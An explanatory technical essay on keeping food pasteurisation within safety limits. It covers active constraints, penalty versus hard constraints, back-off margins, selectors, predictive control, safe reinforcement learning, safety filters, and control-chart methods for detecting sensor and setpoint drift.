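Suppose a juice plant holds juice at a set temperature for 15 seconds, and its validated process requires at least 72.0 °C. Each extra degree costs €4 an hour in steam. If the controller's objective counts only steam, the cheapest permitted setting is exactly 72.0 °C, whichever algorithm the controller uses.

Engineers call such a limit an active constraint. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines it as a constraint that a plant should currently hold at its limiting value to operate at the economic optimum. Skogestad considers tracking these constraints usually the most important part of running a process economically. A process engineer may therefore see a controller that holds the process at a limit as successful, which is correct when the limit is a compressor's top speed. A minimum cooking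 temperature is different because nothing in the objective gets worse as the margin shrinks.

At one canning plant, low steam pressure slowed the heating of a batch, and the operator extended the cook to be safe. The batch took 89 minutes and reached a lethality (F0) of 11.5 minutes, although the plant required only 8. Vilas and Alonso, in *Real Time Optimization of the Sterilization Process in a Canning Industry*, used a model of the retort and the can to calculate how an optimiser would have run the batch with 8 minutes as the minimum lethality. One version kept the operator's temperature, one gave more weight to the food's colour, and one gave more weight to energy. The colour version cooked at 127.6 °C, finished about 27 minutes sooner than the operator and used 5.7% more energy. The energy version cooked at 120.2 °C and used 1.3% less. All three versions ended at the 8-minute minimum.

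Changing the weights moved the process along the boundary but never away from it. Eight minutes is still well above the 3 minutes that gave twelve tenfold reductions in the earlier table, so these cans would probably have been safe. But the optimiser removed the whole safety margin the operator had added, including any allowance for model errors, which Vilas and Alonso left out of their calculation.

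### Penalties and constraints

A designer can tell a controller about a limit by charging it for breaches. The juice controller would then minimise

steam cost + β · max(0, 72.0 − T)

where T is the temperature and β is the charge per degree below the limit. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe this form for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical cost or reward. They warn that good values of β can be hard to find and that the method does not guarantee strict compliance.

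With β at €6 an hour, each degree below 72.0 °C saves €4 of steam and costs €6 in penalties, so the controller stays at the limit. If the gas price rises until a degree of heating costs €7, going below the limit becomes profitable, and the setpoint falls as far as the equipment allows, even though nobody has changed the controller. A squared penalty, which many algorithms handle more easily, lets the setpoint fall below the limit even at the old price. If the penalty is 10 · (72.0 − T)², the cheapest temperature is 72.0 − 4/(2 · 10), or 71.8 °C, and doubling the steam price lowers it to 71.6 °C.

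A hard constraint keeps the temperature limit out of the objective function, so the limit is not traded off against steam cost. If the controller minimises steam cost subject to T ≥ 72.0 °C, the optimal temperature is 72.0 °C at any gas price.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers of deep learning systems should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly for the sake of accountability. A constraint states a level that people can check, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. In the juice plant, an inspector could compare "T ≥ 72.0" with the validated process but could not interpret "β = 6" without knowing the price of steam.

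They also show that sometimes no penalty coefficient works. For example, if x is between 0° and 90° and sin x must stay at or below 0.5, cos x is smallest at 30°. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c · sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0°, where sin x is unnecessarily far below the limit. This happens because the penalised function is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. A process with an objective function of this shape would switch from overcooking to undercooking after a tiny change in the coefficient.

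Experiments on learned models outside process control support the same conclusion. In image-processing tests, *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) found fewer large violations when the training procedure required the constraints to hold than when it applied a fixed penalty for violating them. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. Writing the limit as a constraint specifies what the controller should achieve, but whether the juice stays above 72.0 °C depends on the margin and the method.

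### How large the margin must be

If the setpoint is exactly at the limit, ordinary variation carries the juice below it about half the time. The constraint on the setpoint therefore has to sit higher. Control engineers call this safety margin the back-off. A simple formula for it is

lowest setpoint = critical limit + sensor allowance + z · σ

The sensor allowance covers the largest error the plant expects in its thermometer. The standard deviation σ measures how much the temperature varies around the setpoint, and z sets the accepted probability of a breach. If the variation follows a normal distribution, z = 3.09 gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach at each reading, even when the thermometer reads too high by the whole allowance.

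With an allowance of 0.5 °C and σ = 0.2 °C, the lowest setpoint is 72.0 + 0.5 + 0.62, or about 73.1 °C. If an AI controller holds the temperature more steadily and reduces σ to 0.05 °C, the lowest setpoint falls to about 72.65 °C, and the plant saves almost €2 an hour at the same calculated risk. Reducing the variation and then moving the setpoint closer to the constraint is a legitimate way for an optimiser to save steam. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) calls this the "squeeze and shift" rule.

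The 0.5 °C sensor allowance is different, because steadier control is not evidence that the thermometer is right. The table shows what happens if the optimiser also uses up this allowance and the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high.

| σ | Sensor allowance | Lowest setpoint | Share of time below 72.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | kept | 73.12 °C | 0.1% |
| 0.05 °C | kept | 72.65 °C | 0.1% |
| 0.2 °C | removed | 72.62 °C | 28% |
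| 0.05 °C | removed | 72.15 °C | practically 100% |

Without the allowance, the better controller does more harm because it holds the juice steadily at too low a temperature. Only evidence about the thermometer can justify a smaller allowance, such as evidence that it has been replaced with a more accurate one or is calibrated more often.

Engineers should take σ from unsmoothed readings, preferably from a sensor that the controller does not use. A display that averages the last minute of readings makes the temperature look steadier than it is, and an optimiser that calculates its margin from the averaged signal will set that margin too small.

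If the plant takes a reading every second, a probability of one in a thousand means an average of one low reading every 17 minutes when the thermometer's error is at its worst. Reducing the probability to one in a million requires z = 4.75. That raises the setpoint by a third of a degree when σ is 0.2 °C but by less than a tenth when σ is 0.05 °C, so a plant with steady control could reasonably give up part of its saving for a stricter probability. At such small probabilities, however, the normal distribution may be a poor guide, because a sticking valve or a slug of cold juice can cause larger drops than ordinary variation suggests.

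### Clamps and selectors

The simplest way to enforce the margin is to clamp the setpoint:

T_set = max(T_low, min(T_high, T_AI))

If the clamp runs in separate logic that the AI controller can't change, the local controller always receives a setpoint between T_low and T_high, whatever temperature the AI controller requests. This guarantee requires no model. In the imaginary dairy, a clamp at the operating limit of 73 °C would have ended the drift after ten weeks. But the guarantee covers only the setpoint, and the milk or juice will be hot enough only if the local controller holds the setpoint within the assumed σ and the thermometer is accurate to within its allowance.

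If the AI controller moves the steam valve directly, there is no setpoint to clamp. Engineers can then use a selector, which compares the outputs of several controllers and passes on the largest or the smallest. Skogestad illustrates this with a cow barn ventilated by one fan. The fan normally runs at 50%. One controller speeds it up if carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million, another speeds it up if the barn reaches 20 °C, and a third slows it down if the barn cools to 5 °C. On a cold day with many cows, the first and third controllers conflict. The designer decides in advance which limit matters more and puts the selector for that limit last, next to the fan.

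In a juice heater, an ordinary temperature controller with a setpoint of 72.65 °C could run alongside the AI controller, with a selector sending the larger of the two valve openings to the steam valve. An overheating limit to protect flavour would need a second selector that picks the smaller opening. The safety selector, which picks the larger opening, has to come last, or the flavour limit could override it.

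Selectors can also give softer limits lower priority than hard ones. In a second version of the barn, with a heater, the controller lets the concentration exceed 1,000 ppm when the temperature drops to freezing, but at 3,000 ppm it speeds up the fan regardless of the cold. A food plant could similarly allow other aims to override its operating limit but not its critical limit.

The right constraint is guaranteed to take priority only in steady operation. The temperature may dip below the limit while one controller takes over from another, so the safety controller's setpoint needs a margin that covers this dip. The plant can measure the dip in tests with water. The switching worked well in Skogestad's simulations, but he notes that theoretical questions about stability remain and that with some settings and noisy measurements the switching can become rapid or even chaotic.

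### Predictive control

Model predictive control plans ahead. At each step, the controller uses a model to find the cheapest sequence of future actions that respects the limits:

minimise cost(x₀, u₀) + … + cost(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1})
subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every x_i in X and every u_i in U

Here x is the process state (its temperatures and flows), u is the set of control actions, f is the model, X contains the permitted states and U contains the permitted actions. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the process and plans again. If cold juice will reach the heater in 20 seconds, the controller can start opening the steam valve now.

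*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that model predictive control can guarantee constraints, but only for a particular model of the process. The controller must also avoid any state from which no plan would satisfy the constraints. A juice heater could reach such a state if its metal cooled so far that even a fully open steam valve couldn't reheat the juice in time. Designers usually prevent this by requiring each plan to end in a region where the controller can keep the process safe.

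A plan based on the model's best estimate leaves no margin for error. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) simulated a controller that plans this way on two batch processes whose properties varied randomly from run to run. The controller broke a constraint in 53% of runs of the first process and 66% of runs of the second. The paper explains that such a controller meets its constraints only on average. Its plans ran along the limit, so about half of the random variation pushed the process past it.

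Robust predictive control adds the margin inside the plan. One version calculates a tube, the range of states that disturbances of a stated size could produce, and keeps the whole tube within the limits. The controller is then guaranteed to stay within the limits as long as the disturbances stay within that size. Reiter and colleagues explain that a tube can become unrealistically wide if the calculation ignores the corrections the controller will make later. In a heater, an overly wide tube would mean cooking several degrees hotter than necessary.

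Some optimisers learn from the plant's responses instead of relying on a full model of it. *Robustness of a feedback optimization scheme with application to bioprocess manufacturing* (2021) describes one that adjusts the inputs, measures the outputs and moves towards the optimum. Because the relation between inputs and outputs is unknown, the scheme can't enforce output limits exactly. It guarantees that violations stay within a calculable bound and that the process eventually settles within the limits. This may suit a product that the plant can retest or blend, but juice bottled before the process settled would be under-heated.

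An optimiser that allows for measurement noise can still violate a constraint. In simulations for *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013), an optimiser worked with noisy measurements of its constraints and left a margin of three standard deviations, which it reduced as it averaged more measurements. After 500 steps in one test, it had settled on settings that slightly violated the true constraint. The paper attributes this to the probabilistic nature of the bound and recommends a higher confidence level.

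### Reinforcement learning with tightened limits

The standard way to add constraints to reinforcement learning is to require that the expected total of some measure of constraint violation stay below a threshold. Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety, because it allows individual violations as long as the average is acceptable. A juice controller could meet such a constraint while underheating one batch in a thousand. Bloor and colleagues argue that process plants typically need limits that hold at every time step, both while the controller learns and afterwards.

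A chance constraint is stricter. It requires

P(all limits hold throughout the run) ≥ 1 − ω

where ω is the accepted share of bad runs. The word "throughout" matters. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of breach at each of 100 independent readings, about 10% of runs would contain at least one breach.

Pan and colleagues built a controller to meet a chance constraint. One neural network learns the value of each action. Others learn, for each limit, the worst violation that will follow from an action later in the run. The controller then chooses the most valuable action u in state x that satisfies

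G(x, u) + b ≤ 0

where G is the predicted worst violation, negative when the process stays within the limit, and b is the back-off. To set b, they simulated 1,000 runs, counted how many broke a limit, and adjusted b until the share matched their target.

They tested it on the two simulated processes that had caused trouble for predictive control. In the first, microbes make phycocyanin, a natural food colorant, and in the second, a chemical reactor must stay below 420 K.

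| Simulated process | Runs with a violation, without back-off | With back-off | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phycocyanin | 82% | 1% | 0.169 to 0.166 (−2%) |
| Chemical reactor | 44% | 9% | 680 to 532 (−22%) |

The output lost to safety therefore depends heavily on the process. In the reactor, even a fairly lax target of 10% reduced output by over a fifth. The comparison with predictive control was also somewhat unfair, since Pan and colleagues gave the predictive controller no back-off.

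The back-offs were tuned and tested on simulations of the same model, which is the more serious weakness for a food plant. The 1% is the violation rate to expect if the real plant varies exactly as the simulator does. Even then, the estimate is based on 400 test runs, of which about four broke a limit, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.5%. At a 1% rate, a plant that cooks ten batches a day would under-process one batch every ten days on average. Showing by simulation that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation, on a simulator accurate enough for the results to hold for the real plant.

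### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the AI controller free to propose anything and checks each proposal before it reaches the plant. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, presented a version that uses predictive control for the check:

minimise ‖u_AI − u₀‖
subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every x_i in X, every u_i in U, and x_N in S

The filter searches for a plan that ends in S and whose first action u₀ is as close as possible to the proposal u_AI. S is a set of states where a proven controller keeps the process safe. If the proposal can start such a plan, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that can. If it finds no plan, it continues with the plan from the previous step, and when that runs out, the proven controller takes over.

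In the juice plant, the proven controller could be the ordinary one with a fixed setpoint of 74 °C. Suppose the AI controller proposes closing the steam valve. The juice would cool by 0.1 °C a second and, because of the heater's lag, keep cooling for ten seconds after the valve reopened. The filter therefore has to reopen the valve at 73.0 °C to keep the juice from falling below 72.0 °C. The sealed safety computer in a US pasteurizer can wait until the milk reaches its temperature limit because it diverts the milk instead of reheating it.

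Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the filter keeps the process within its limits at all future times with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the model's error stays within a bound with that same probability and that the current state is known. It also assumes that the set S and its controller exist, that the process is controllable enough to correct small deviations, and that a safe plan is available at the start. The limits must be tighter for later steps of each plan, because errors accumulate.

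The guarantee holds for any amount of tightening if the model error is small enough, but the theorem does not give a number for a particular plant. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding one through repeated simulation, which brings back some of the uncertainty the proof was meant to remove. In their example, a learning method had to swing a simulated pendulum upright without overshooting. Their settings imply that the limits at the end of a 20-step plan were 38% tighter than the real ones. The method succeeded after eight attempts with no violations, but broke the limits when run without the filter. A pendulum has two state variables and reacts at once, so the result is weak evidence for how the filter would perform on a retort full of cans.

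The same two researchers later warned that small departures from the model can make such a filter fail. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mechanism with softened constraints, so that the filter always has a plan and steers the process back towards safety. This helps a robot that has strayed slightly off its path, but it would not fix juice that had already passed through while the heater was too cold. The plant would still need a way to divert that under-heated juice.

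Fallback is easier in a retort because lethality never decreases during a cook. The filter can nearly always make a batch safe by cooking it longer, if the steam supply works and the load is still inside. Doing so overcooks the food and delays the schedule.

### Safe settings in unsafe combinations

Suppose scientists have validated two processes for the juice: 72.0 °C for 15 seconds and 70.0 °C for 29 seconds. With a z-value of 7 °C, they are equally lethal. An engineer then limits the AI controller to temperatures between 70 and 76 °C and holding times between 15 and 29 seconds. These limits allow 70.0 °C for 15 seconds, which has only 52% of the required killing effect. An optimiser that minimises heating costs and maximises throughput will select this treatment because it combines the lowest permitted temperature with the shortest permitted holding time.

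A joint constraint closes the gap by limiting the combination:

t · 10^((T − 72)/7) ≥ 15 seconds

If the pump runs 10% faster, the holding time t shortens and the temperature must rise by 0.29 °C. Vilas and Alonso used a constraint of this type. Their separate ranges would have allowed a retort at 110 °C with no heating time, but the requirement for 8 minutes of lethality ruled that out.

The joint constraint is only as reliable as its z-value. If the most resistant organism in the juice had a z-value of 5 °C, 29 seconds at 70.0 °C would provide only 77% of the effect of 15 seconds at 72.0 °C. The plant could avoid this dependence by clamping the temperature to at least 72.0 °C and the time to at least 15 seconds, but it could then no longer use the cooler process. As a compromise, the plant could let the controller choose only from a list of validated combinations. Regulation may require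 something similar. Vilas and Alonso kept the temperature constant during each cook partly because food control agencies must validate new profiles, such as those with a varying temperature, before a cannery can use them.

### Wrong readings and changing plants

Every method described here acts on measured or estimated values, so it protects the juice only while the thermometer's error stays within the sensor allowance. Proofs for safety filters usually assume that the controller has the exact state. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) presents what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first predictive filter for processes where the controller must infer the state from measurements. Canning is such a process, because no plant measures lethality directly. If the same heat-flow model is used to choose the cook and to check it, an error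 in that model affects both steps.

Model drift can also invalidate a guarantee. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) notes that past data may no longer represent a plant after fouling, ageing or modifications. Suppose deposits on the juice heater lengthen its lag from ten seconds to fifteen. The filter still waits until the juice cools to 73.0 °C before reheating, and the juice now falls to 71.5 °C. The guarantee fails even though its proof was correct, because the proof assumed a ten-second lag.

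The plant could design for the longer lag from the start, so that the filter intervenes at 73.5 °C. This robust bound costs up to €2 an hour in steam while the heater is clean, and it protects the juice only until the lag exceeds fifteen seconds. The plant can also compare each prediction with the measurement that follows, and switch to the fixed setpoint of 74 °C when the difference exceeds the assumed bound. That would cost about €5.40 an hour more than running at 72.65 °C, until an engineer cleaned the heater or corrected the model. The comparison would not reveal a slowly drifting thermometer if the model kept learning from it, because the predictions would drift with the readings.

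## What statistics can show about detecting drift

Clamps, predictive controllers and safety filters protect food only while the thermometer, the heater and the model behave roughly as their designers assumed. A plant can check those assumptions with a control chart, which compares a stream of the plant's readings with a reference value and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than ordinary variation would usually produce. Engineers can calculate in advance how long a chart will take to detect a given change and how often it will raise a false alarm.

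### Three kinds of control chart

Suppose the imaginary dairy records its milk temperature every hour. While the setpoint stays at 74 °C, the readings x vary around it with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 °C, and each reading is independent of the one before. The reference value μ₀ is 74 °C, and

y = (x − μ₀)/σ

is the distance of a reading from the reference in standard deviations.

The simplest chart, the Shewhart chart, has fixed alarm thresholds at μ₀ ± 3σ, here 73.4 and 74.6 °C. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside by chance, which means a false alarm about every 370 readings. The chart treats each reading separately, so a hundred readings in a row at 73.8 °C would not trigger it.

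The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart averages past readings and gives the latest ones the most weight:

z_n = λ·x_n + (1 − λ)·z_{n−1}

The chart raises an alarm when z differs from μ₀ by more than L·σ·√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, this limit is 0.98σ, or just under 0.2 °C. The limit can be this small because averaging cancels much of the random variation. Statisticians have proposed many refinements of this chart, including some that wait for several suspicious values before raising an alarm. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared variants of that kind with the plain chart and found them not worth the effort.

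The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps two running totals, one for high readings and one for low readings:

C⁺_n = max(0, C⁺_{n−1} + y_n − k)
C⁻_n = max(0, C⁻_{n−1} − y_n − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds h. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, in units of σ. A reading of 73.7 °C is 1.5σ low and adds 1.0 to the low total, so five or six such readings in a row trigger an alarm. A reading less than 0.1 °C low reduces the total. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting k to half the shift to be detected gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. The usual k of 0.5 is therefore best for detecting a shift of 1σ.

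The table shows the average number of readings before each chart raises an alarm, from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

| Lasting shift in the mean | Fixed threshold, 3σ | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ (0.1 °C) | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1σ (0.2 °C) | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ (0.4 °C) | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
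| 3σ (0.6 °C) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The chapter computed the CUSUM figures with software that Knoth (2024) documents in *Package 'spc'*. Two commercial statistics programs, JMP and SigmaXL, also give 465.44 readings to a false alarm and 10.38 to detection of a 1σ shift. A standard approximation allows a check by hand. With d as the shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166, the average number of readings before one of the totals reaches h is about

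(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1)/(2d²)

The formula gives 10.3 for a 1σ shift. For a 0.5σ shift, d is zero and the formula reduces to b², or 38.0. With no shift, it gives 938 for each total and therefore 469 for the two together.

In the dairy, the AI controller's first weekly reduction of 0.1 °C is a shift of 0.5σ. The CUSUM chart would detect it after 38 hours on average, about ten weeks before the setpoint passes the operating limit. The chart requires neither AI nor expensive equipment, but someone has to keep the reference at 74 °C and act on the alarm.

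The fixed threshold detects large, sudden changes slightly faster, so plants often run both charts together. A CUSUM chart can start with its totals at h/2 instead of zero. This shortens the average time to detect a 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. This setting would suit the hours after a thermometer replacement or a software update, when a fault is more likely than usual.

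### False alarms with fifty charts

A food plant can easily tolerate one false alarm every 465 hours, or about every 19 days, but it may want to chart 50 temperatures, flows and pressures. If these vary independently, the plant would get a false alarm about every 9.3 hours, or 2.6 a day and 940 a year. With a reading every minute instead of every hour, it would get 155 a day.

A chart takes about 10 readings to detect a real shift of 1σ, and by then one of the other 49 charts will probably have raised a false alarm. If the plant has six real drifts a year, fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. If operators spent 15 minutes on each false alarm, they would lose 235 hours a year, and most would soon start spending less time on each alarm. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI systems can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. It also advises plants to compare the number of false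 positives with the base rate of true ones, a ratio of about 157 to 1 in this example.

The plant can reduce false alarms by raising h. By the approximation above, h = 8.9 returns the 50 charts to a combined rate of one false alarm every 465 readings. The average time to detect a 1σ shift then rises from 10 readings to 18, and for a 0.5σ shift it rises from 38 to about 100. This trade-off is worthwhile for slow drift, because the dairy would detect the first reduction after about four days instead of two, still many weeks before the milk becomes unsafe. Sudden faults need a faster response, which the flow diversion device already provides.

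Percentages can make the alarm load look smaller than it is. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, converts false-positive rates into alarms per day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 1%, which a vendor might advertise as 99% specificity, then means about 29 false alarms a day, or more than one an hour. A rate of 0.1% means about three a day.

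### Why feedback hides sensor drift

All these calculations assume that a fault changes the readings. When the faulty thermometer is the one that the controller uses, it does not. Let x be the true temperature, b the thermometer's error, and y the reading:

y = x + b

The local controller adjusts the steam valve until the reading equals the setpoint r. Then x + b = r, so

x = r − b

The reading equals the setpoint whatever the value of b, and the whole error ends up in the food.

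Suppose the juice plant, whose critical limit is 72.0 °C, runs at a setpoint of 72.3 °C with a thermometer that reads 0.5 °C high. The display shows 72.3 °C, but the juice is at 71.8 °C and under-heated. A CUSUM chart of the readings would show a steady process. If the error builds up over three months and the controller corrects deviations within about a minute, the reading departs from the setpoint by only a few millionths of a degree at any time, which is too little for any statistical method to recover the error.

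The same algebra applies outside food. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) states that if the control law for a device that splits water with electric current ignores a sensor fault, the measured current converges to the setpoint but the actual current does not. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes more generally that feedback weakens the visible effects of a fault, which makes faults harder to detect in a controlled system.

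The error does appear in measurements that the controller does not hold constant. A second, independent thermometer would read 71.8 °C, and the plant could chart the difference between the two readings. If random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.07 °C and the error grows steadily to 0.5 °C over three months, hourly readings on a CUSUM chart would reveal the error in the second week, when it is still about 0.05 °C. The two thermometers may also differ for harmless reasons, such as uneven mixing in the pipe, and detection would then take longer.

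The heater's steam use and valve position provide another check. Suppose the juice enters the heater at 47.3 °C and the readings show it warming by 25.0 °C, when the true rise is only 24.5 °C. The heater then uses 2% less steam than the readings imply, and the steam valve is slightly more closed. Neither change proves much on its own. Lower steam use can look like better efficiency, and deposits on the heater make the valve open further, which could cancel the effect.

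An energy balance combines these clues into an estimate of the outlet temperature:

T_est = T_in + Q/(m·c)

Here Q is the heat the steam delivers per second, m is the mass of juice flowing through per second, and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of juice by one degree. With perfect meters, the estimate is 71.8 °C. An error of 1% in the steam or flow meter moves it by about 0.25 °C, so a plant with ordinary meters could just about detect an error of half a degree. Constant meter errors matter little if the plant compares the estimate with a freshly calibrated thermometer at the start and then charts only the changes.

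Statisticians and control engineers proposed combining their methods decades ago. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) recommended using feedback to remove predictable variation and then monitoring the complete system for unexpected causes. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues) notes that a single multivariate chart can cover both the values a controller holds steady and the values it adjusts, but that separate charts may make a disturbance easier to understand. Either way, monitoring a pasteurizer means charting the steam valve as well as the temperature.

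How quickly a monitor responds can depend on the statistic and the type of fault. *OperAItor* (2026) monitored a simulated chemical plant with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that learns how sensor readings normally vary together. PCA produces two statistics: T², which measures how far the plant has moved within its normal pattern, and Q, which measures how badly the readings break that pattern. At minute 15 of one test, the study introduced a bias in a pressure sensor that the controller was using. The monitor confirmed a fault within one minute, mainly because Q rose as the reading stopped agreeing with the other sensors. The larger response in T² developed only around minute 47, after the false reading had affected the plant's operation. The monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradually failing control valve, because the valve's effect on the pressure had to build up first.

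Sensor drift does not always matter. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation controllers that increase airflow when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. With eight times the normal sensor drift, a controller made a different decision from one with perfect information 7% of the time, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed, probably because an occasional wrong decision has little effect on average air quality over a month. By contrast, if a juice plant runs 0.3 °C above its critical limit, a sensor that reads 0.5 °C too high puts all the juice below the limit.

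### Why a moving baseline hides slow drift

Many monitors compare the current reading with a recent average instead of a fixed reference. This avoids false alarms when a plant changes with the seasons, but it also hides slow drift. Suppose the baseline m follows the reading x with a time constant τ:

dm/dt = (x − m)/τ

If x falls steadily at a rate s, the gap between the baseline and the reading after time t is

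m − x = s·τ·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The gap grows, then levels off at sτ, the drift rate times the time constant. For a drift of 0.01 °C an hour and a time constant of 10 hours, it reaches 0.063 °C after 10 hours and never exceeds 0.1 °C. After 230 hours the temperature has fallen by 2.3 °C, which is the dairy's whole margin. The monitor still shows a difference of 0.1 °C, so an alarm set at 0.3 °C would never go off.

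The dairy's drift is slower, at 0.1 °C a week. A baseline with a time constant of one week would trail it by 0.1 °C, and one of a month would trail it by about 0.4 °C. A plain average over the last W hours trails a drift of s °C per hour by about sW/2. Retraining a detector every month on the previous month's data also shifts its baseline to each lower temperature.

A moving baseline compares each reading with an average that moves with the readings. The EWMA chart uses the same kind of average but compares it with a fixed μ₀, so the whole drift eventually shows.

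An adaptive threshold can weaken an alarm even if the reference stays fixed. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) presents a drift detector for industrial data that measures how far each new window of data differs from a reference distribution. It sets its threshold from the distribution of earlier differences, which changes as windows accumulate. The developers chose this because they considered static thresholds unworkable for data that fluctuates so much. Their approach may be right for deciding when to retrain a model, but it is risky for a food-safety margin because differences that grow slowly enough could raise the threshold without triggering an alarm.

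Detectors that measure only changes between readings have no reference level. Blakely tested one on recorded data after adding a constant offset to some of the signals. He measured its performance as the probability that a disturbed reading scores as more suspicious than a normal one (the AUC). On data from a real plant, the AUC was 0.500, which is no better than chance. When he pinned sensors at a fixed value, the AUC fell to about 0.44, because a frozen sensor varies less than a working one and so scored as less suspicious. A PCA detector that compares levels had an AUC of 1.0000 on the same frozen sensors.

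To detect slow drift, a plant therefore needs fixed values for the critical limit, the reference temperature from the validated process, and σ from a period of known good operation, as well as at least one fixed copy of any model used for comparison. Software should not update these automatically, and the plant should change them only through the procedure it uses to change the process itself. It can still run a moving baseline alongside them to detect sudden faults.

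CISA likewise advises plants to establish a known good state and safe operating bounds that can reveal AI drift. It also suggests that, as practices mature, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection. Anomaly detection is a useful addition to a fixed limit, but a food plant should be careful about relying on it instead, because it can flag a temperature that is unusual but safe and miss an unsafe one that has become usual.

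### When an optimiser keeps moving the setpoint

Control charts were designed for a process that is supposed to stay the same. An AI controller changes the setpoint on purpose, perhaps every hour, as throughput and energy prices change. If the juice plant's controller moves the setpoint anywhere between 72.7 and 74.7 °C, a chart with a reference of 73.7 °C and a σ of 0.2 °C will raise frequent alarms. If engineers then recalculated σ from the new data, the 3σ thresholds would lie almost 2 °C from the reference, because the setpoint changes alone have a standard deviation of about 0.6 °C if all values in the range are equally common. The lower threshold would be below the critical limit.

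Another common response is to chart the reading minus the current setpoint. This removes the false alarms and shows whether the local controller is holding the setpoint, but it also hides parameter drift.

Frequent readings cause a separate problem, because successive temperatures in a heated pipe are similar. If consecutive readings have correlation φ, and the correlation decays geometrically as readings get further apart, n readings carry about as much information on the mean as n·(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.9, an hour of one-minute readings carries about as much as three independent readings. A CUSUM chart designed for independent readings will flag ordinary slow fluctuations as shifts and raise far more false alarms than the table above suggests.

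Widening the limits to remove these alarms makes detection slower. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) calculated this for a chart of the ratio of two quantities, with limits set to give a false alarm every 200 samples. In one case, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the average time to detect a 1% change from 4.0 samples to 7.2. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) cites a comparison in which CUSUM, EWMA and Shewhart charts each performed best for a different type of correlation. A plant should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own records instead of taking it from a table.

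### Monitoring residuals and the distance to the limit

Engineers can remove the effects of both deliberate changes and correlation by charting residuals, the differences between measurements and a model's predictions. In the juice plant, the energy balance can serve as the model. When the AI controller lowers the setpoint, the steam flow and the thermometer reading fall together, so the residual stays near zero. When the thermometer drifts 0.5 °C high, the residual rises by 0.5 °C.

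Predicting each temperature from the one before is an easy way to remove the correlation between successive readings, but it also hides most of a sustained shift. With φ = 0.9, the model assumes that 90% of any deviation will remain at the next reading. If the mean shifts by 0.2 °C, the first residual is 0.2 °C, but every later one is only 0.02 °C because the model is now predicting from readings that have already shifted. A slow drift does not produce even the large first residual. Models that predict a sensor from other sensors avoid this problem, provided that their parameters stay fixed. If the model keeps learning, its baseline can move with the drift.

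Residuals do not show whether the food is safe. If the setpoint slides below the critical limit, a good model predicts the low temperature correctly and the residual stays at zero. The plant therefore also has to chart the distance to the limit. The next table compares four charts in the juice plant and the change each would show.

| Quantity on the chart | Setpoint slides by 1.0 °C | Control thermometer drifts 0.5 °C high | Both thermometers drift 0.5 °C high |
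|---|---|---|---|
| Reading minus current setpoint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading minus critical limit | −1.0 °C | 0 | 0 |
| Reading minus second thermometer | 0 | +0.5 °C | 0 |
| Reading minus energy-balance estimate | 0 | +0.5 °C | +0.5 °C |

Together, charts of the distance to the limit and the energy-balance residual detect all three faults. The chart that plants with automatic control are most likely to have already plots the reading against its setpoint, and it misses all three.

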